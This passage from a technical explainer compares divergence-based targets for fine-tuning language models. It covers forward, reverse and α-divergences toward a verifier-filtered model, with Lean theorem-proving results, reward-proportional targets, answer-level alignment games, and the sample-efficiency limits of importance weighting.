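Forward KL gives very large rewards to responses that are much less likely under the policy than under the target, so one rare sample can dominate a batch. Reverse KL gives an infinite penalty to any response that has zero probability under the target. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, keeps that penalty finite, and its reward for responses that the policy makes too unlikely grows only logarithmically. If the target is the tilted distribution, the reverse KL row is the penalised reward of RLHF, divided by β and shifted by a constant.

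Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on 13 tasks, including avoiding social bias, summarising accurately and writing code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task, but Jensen–Shannon often gave a good balance between meeting the constraint and keeping variety. The differences persisted as model size increased from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

On many targets, training with Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a lower forward KL than training with forward KL itself. This advantage must come from easier optimisation, probably because the updates are less noisy. The network's limits can't explain it, because a perfect optimiser of forward KL would find the policy with the lowest forward KL among those the network can represent.

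### Aiming at the filtered model

A correct answer to a mathematics problem is a constraint on a single response, so the same tools apply to verifiers. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the filtered model p* as the target. Reverse KL is infinite for this target, so they use α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. Up to a constant factor, the reward for a response is

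(p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

which they cap at 10. For the policy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), subtracting the average reward gives these values.

| α | A (incorrect) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.84 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| 0.999 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At α = 0.999, B and C get the same reward, and training is almost identical to reinforcement learning on the verifier's 0/1 reward without a KL penalty. Lower values of α put more weight on restoring the balance between B and C.

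Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into a penalty for incorrect answers and a term for how far the mix of correct answers is from the filtered model's. The reference model is 50% correct with exactly the right mix, while the policy (0.10, 0.88, 0.02) is 90% correct but almost never gives C. The reference model has the lower forward KL, 0.69 against 0.97. At α = 0.9, the other policy has the lower divergence, 1.40 against 5.16, because the penalty for incorrect answers dominates.

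They tested the method on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 theorems and held out another 200. Pass@256 measures how many theorems the model proves at least once in 256 attempts. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
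|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% |

Raising α increases accuracy but reduces coverage of the theorems. Training with α = 0.999 and training with GRPO without a penalty both made many theorems of medium difficulty easy, but left some hard ones with no proof in 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, this happened to only three theorems.

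The trade-off is convincing, but the lead over the best alternatives is small. Each theorem accounts for half a percentage point, so α = 0.25 proved four more theorems than the base model and three more than GRPO with a penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues also tried 13 values of α, and pass@256 fell from 86.0% to 81.5% between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97. This suggests that differences of several theorems can be noise.

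They blame the lost variety on reverse KL. Their GRPO runs are weak evidence for this, since the run that lost coverage had no KL penalty, and so no tilted distribution as a target, while the run with a penalty kept its coverage. They also note that different values of α could lead to different policies either because the network can't represent the target or because training takes a different path. They suggest raising α gradually during training to test this, but haven't done so.

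Dymetman, a co-author of both the GDC paper and this one, argues that targeting the filtered model directly avoids the collapse in his toy experiment. But in that experiment, the closest bigram policy in forward KL was hardly more accurate than the reference model. The Lean results show a similar but less extreme shortfall in accuracy. The filtered model proves on its first attempt every theorem that the base model has any chance of proving, whereas the run with α = 0.25 succeeded on the first attempt 62% of the time.

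### Targets proportional to reward

Another way to turn a reward into a target is to make each response's probability proportional to its reward. If we ignore the reference model, the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in the running example give probabilities of 0, 0.33 and 0.67.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives this target for its method, inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. In a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, the score of outcome i then changes at the rate

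r(i) − π(i) Σ r(k).

Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rates are −1.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 1.4 for C. All three rates are zero at (0, 0.33, 0.67). The algorithm has to treat the probability it divides by as a constant. Otherwise, the average scaled reward is the sum of the rewards, 3, for every policy that can produce B and C, so there is nothing to optimise. Adding a KL penalty with β = 1 moves the point where all three rates are zero to about (0.04, 0.38, 0.58).

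Exponential tilting and proportional targets differ in which features of the reward they ignore.

| Rewards | Tilted distribution, β = 1 | Proportional target |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | (0, 0.33, 0.67) |
| 10, 11, 12 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | (0.30, 0.33, 0.36) |
| 0, 2, 4 | (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) | (0, 0.33, 0.67) |
| −1, 0, 1 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | None |

A target proportional to the reward doesn't depend on the reward's units, but it requires non-negative rewards with a meaningful zero, which comparisons can't provide. A verifier's 0/1 rewards have a natural zero, so the target splits probability evenly between the two correct answers, giving (0, 0.5, 0.5). The filtered model would instead keep the reference model's 3 to 2 ratio between them.

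An even split makes sense for a small set of distinct outcomes, such as candidate molecules, but less sense for free text, where it would give an awkward correct sentence the same probability as a natural one. The algorithm estimates an outcome's probability by how often it occurs in a group of samples. If every response in the group is worded differently, all the estimates are equal, and dividing by them changes nothing. An outcome with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight.

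Sampling in proportion to reward comes from generative flow networks, and FlowRL (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. The inverse-scaling paper compares its algorithm with FlowRL and GRPO on a grid with several equally rewarded regions. In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL both converged to one region, while the new algorithm covered all of them and reduced the distance from the target by about 90%. In four dimensions, the reduction was about 30%. FlowRL's distances were identical to GRPO's in both cases. This is odd for a method designed to preserve variety, so an independent comparison would be useful.

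### Targets over final answers

For many questions, people care about the final answer and not the reasoning behind it. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) combines a developer's stated objective for the distribution of final answers with the usual KL penalty on whole responses. This objective is hard to compute because a final answer's probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that ends in it, and there are far too many to add up.

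They rewrite the problem as a game between the policy and a second distribution, g, over final answers. For a fixed g, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) g(answer in y).

The policy's part of the game is then ordinary KL-penalised training with β log g as the reward, so GRPO can be used for it. The second player adjusts g to the policy's current answers. At the equilibrium, the policy solves the original problem.

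Mohri and colleagues call g the target, but it can differ from the policy's final distribution of answers. Suppose A and B reach one final answer and C reaches another. If g is split evenly between the two answers, it multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by the same factor, so the policy stays at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and C's answer still appears 20% of the time. To make the two answers equally common, g has to be 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The policy is then (0.31, 0.19, 0.50), the same as under the earlier constraint that C should make up half of all answers.

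The choice of objective determines how g moves. To promote diversity, the developer can use the entropy of the answers as the objective, and the algorithm then gives a response more reward the rarer its final answer is within the group. With equal weight on entropy and the KL penalty, C's share in the example rises from 20% to 33%. This objective also rewards rare wrong answers, so it needs a verifier. For safety or fairness, the developer can require an average, such as the average toxicity score, to stay below a limit. The algorithm then raises a penalty weight while the policy exceeds the limit, so it learns something like GDC's λ during training.

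The language model experiments test only a third objective, coherence, which requires a model to give the same answers to a question and its paraphrase. Two algorithms train for coherence without using correct answers. Both pool the model's answers to the two versions of the question. One rewards responses that agree with the majority, and the other rewards responses similar to the rest of the pool.

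| Model | GSM8K: before | Majority | Similarity | TriviaQA: before | Majority | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 33.0% | 32.9% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.2% | 69.4% | 72.7% | 39.1% | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 73.7% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 45.5% |

The gains on GSM8K's mathematics questions are substantial for training without labels. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge by exact match, the majority rule had almost no effect. Majority voting can only reinforce answers a model already favors, so if C were the correct answer in the example, training would make it rarer. Mohri and colleagues compare the trained models only with the untrained ones, so the results don't show how much the paraphrases add to simple majority voting.

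### Rare successes and noisy weights

Stating a target distribution precisely does not make it easier to sample from. One constraint that Khalifa and colleagues used requires a text to contain the word "amusing". The filtered model for this constraint is well defined, but only about 1 in 17,000 samples from GPT-2, the reference model, satisfies it.

Even when sampling from q produces suitable responses, unequal importance weights waste much of the data. As a rule of thumb, n weighted samples from q are about as useful as n/C samples from the target, where C is the coverage coefficient, here the sum of p(y)²/q(y). If the target is for 50% of biographies to be about women and the starting share is 7.4%, C is 3.6, so 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 2,700 from the target. For "amusing", C is about 17,000, so 10,000 samples are equivalent to less than one.

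Sampling from the current policy lowers C as training progresses. This is the main advantage of DPG over rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which draws responses from the base model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. Kruszewski and colleagues show that both methods minimise the forward KL to the filtered model. But DPG still has to sample a correct response before it can learn. If the base model proves a theorem once in 100 attempts, 96% of groups of four attempts contain no correct proof and provide no signal.

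Their small groups also limit how much the policy can learn about variety from each update. They estimate Z from the same four responses they score, so the estimated ratio p*(y)/π(y) is the response's weight divided by the group's average weight. If only one response is correct, this ratio is always 4, whether the policy gives that proof constantly or has never given it before. Only a group with at least two different correct proofs contains information about the balance between them. Estimating Z in advance from 128 base-model samples would avoid this problem, but it gave no clear improvement in their experiments.

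### Who chooses the target?

Annotators have some influence on the target when developers fit a reward model to comparisons, but in GDC the developer chooses the features, the classifier that detects them and the required averages. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that developers should disclose their target so that they are easier to hold accountable. They also warn that their method follows the verifier less strictly than reinforcement learning does, which matters little for proofs but could matter more when the constraint is a rule about behaviour.

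A published constraint only partly describes the target, because the reference model determines everything the constraint leaves open. Raising women from 7.4% to 50% of biographies multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by 12.5 in every profession. If the reference model wrote about women in 2% of its biographies of scientists and 20% of its biographies of artists, those shares would rise to 20% and 76% in the target. Women would be the subjects of 50% of biographies overall, but four out of five biographies of scientists would still be about men. A developer who wants half in each profession has to add a constraint for each one. Two developers who announce the same 50% but start from different models are also training towards different distributions.
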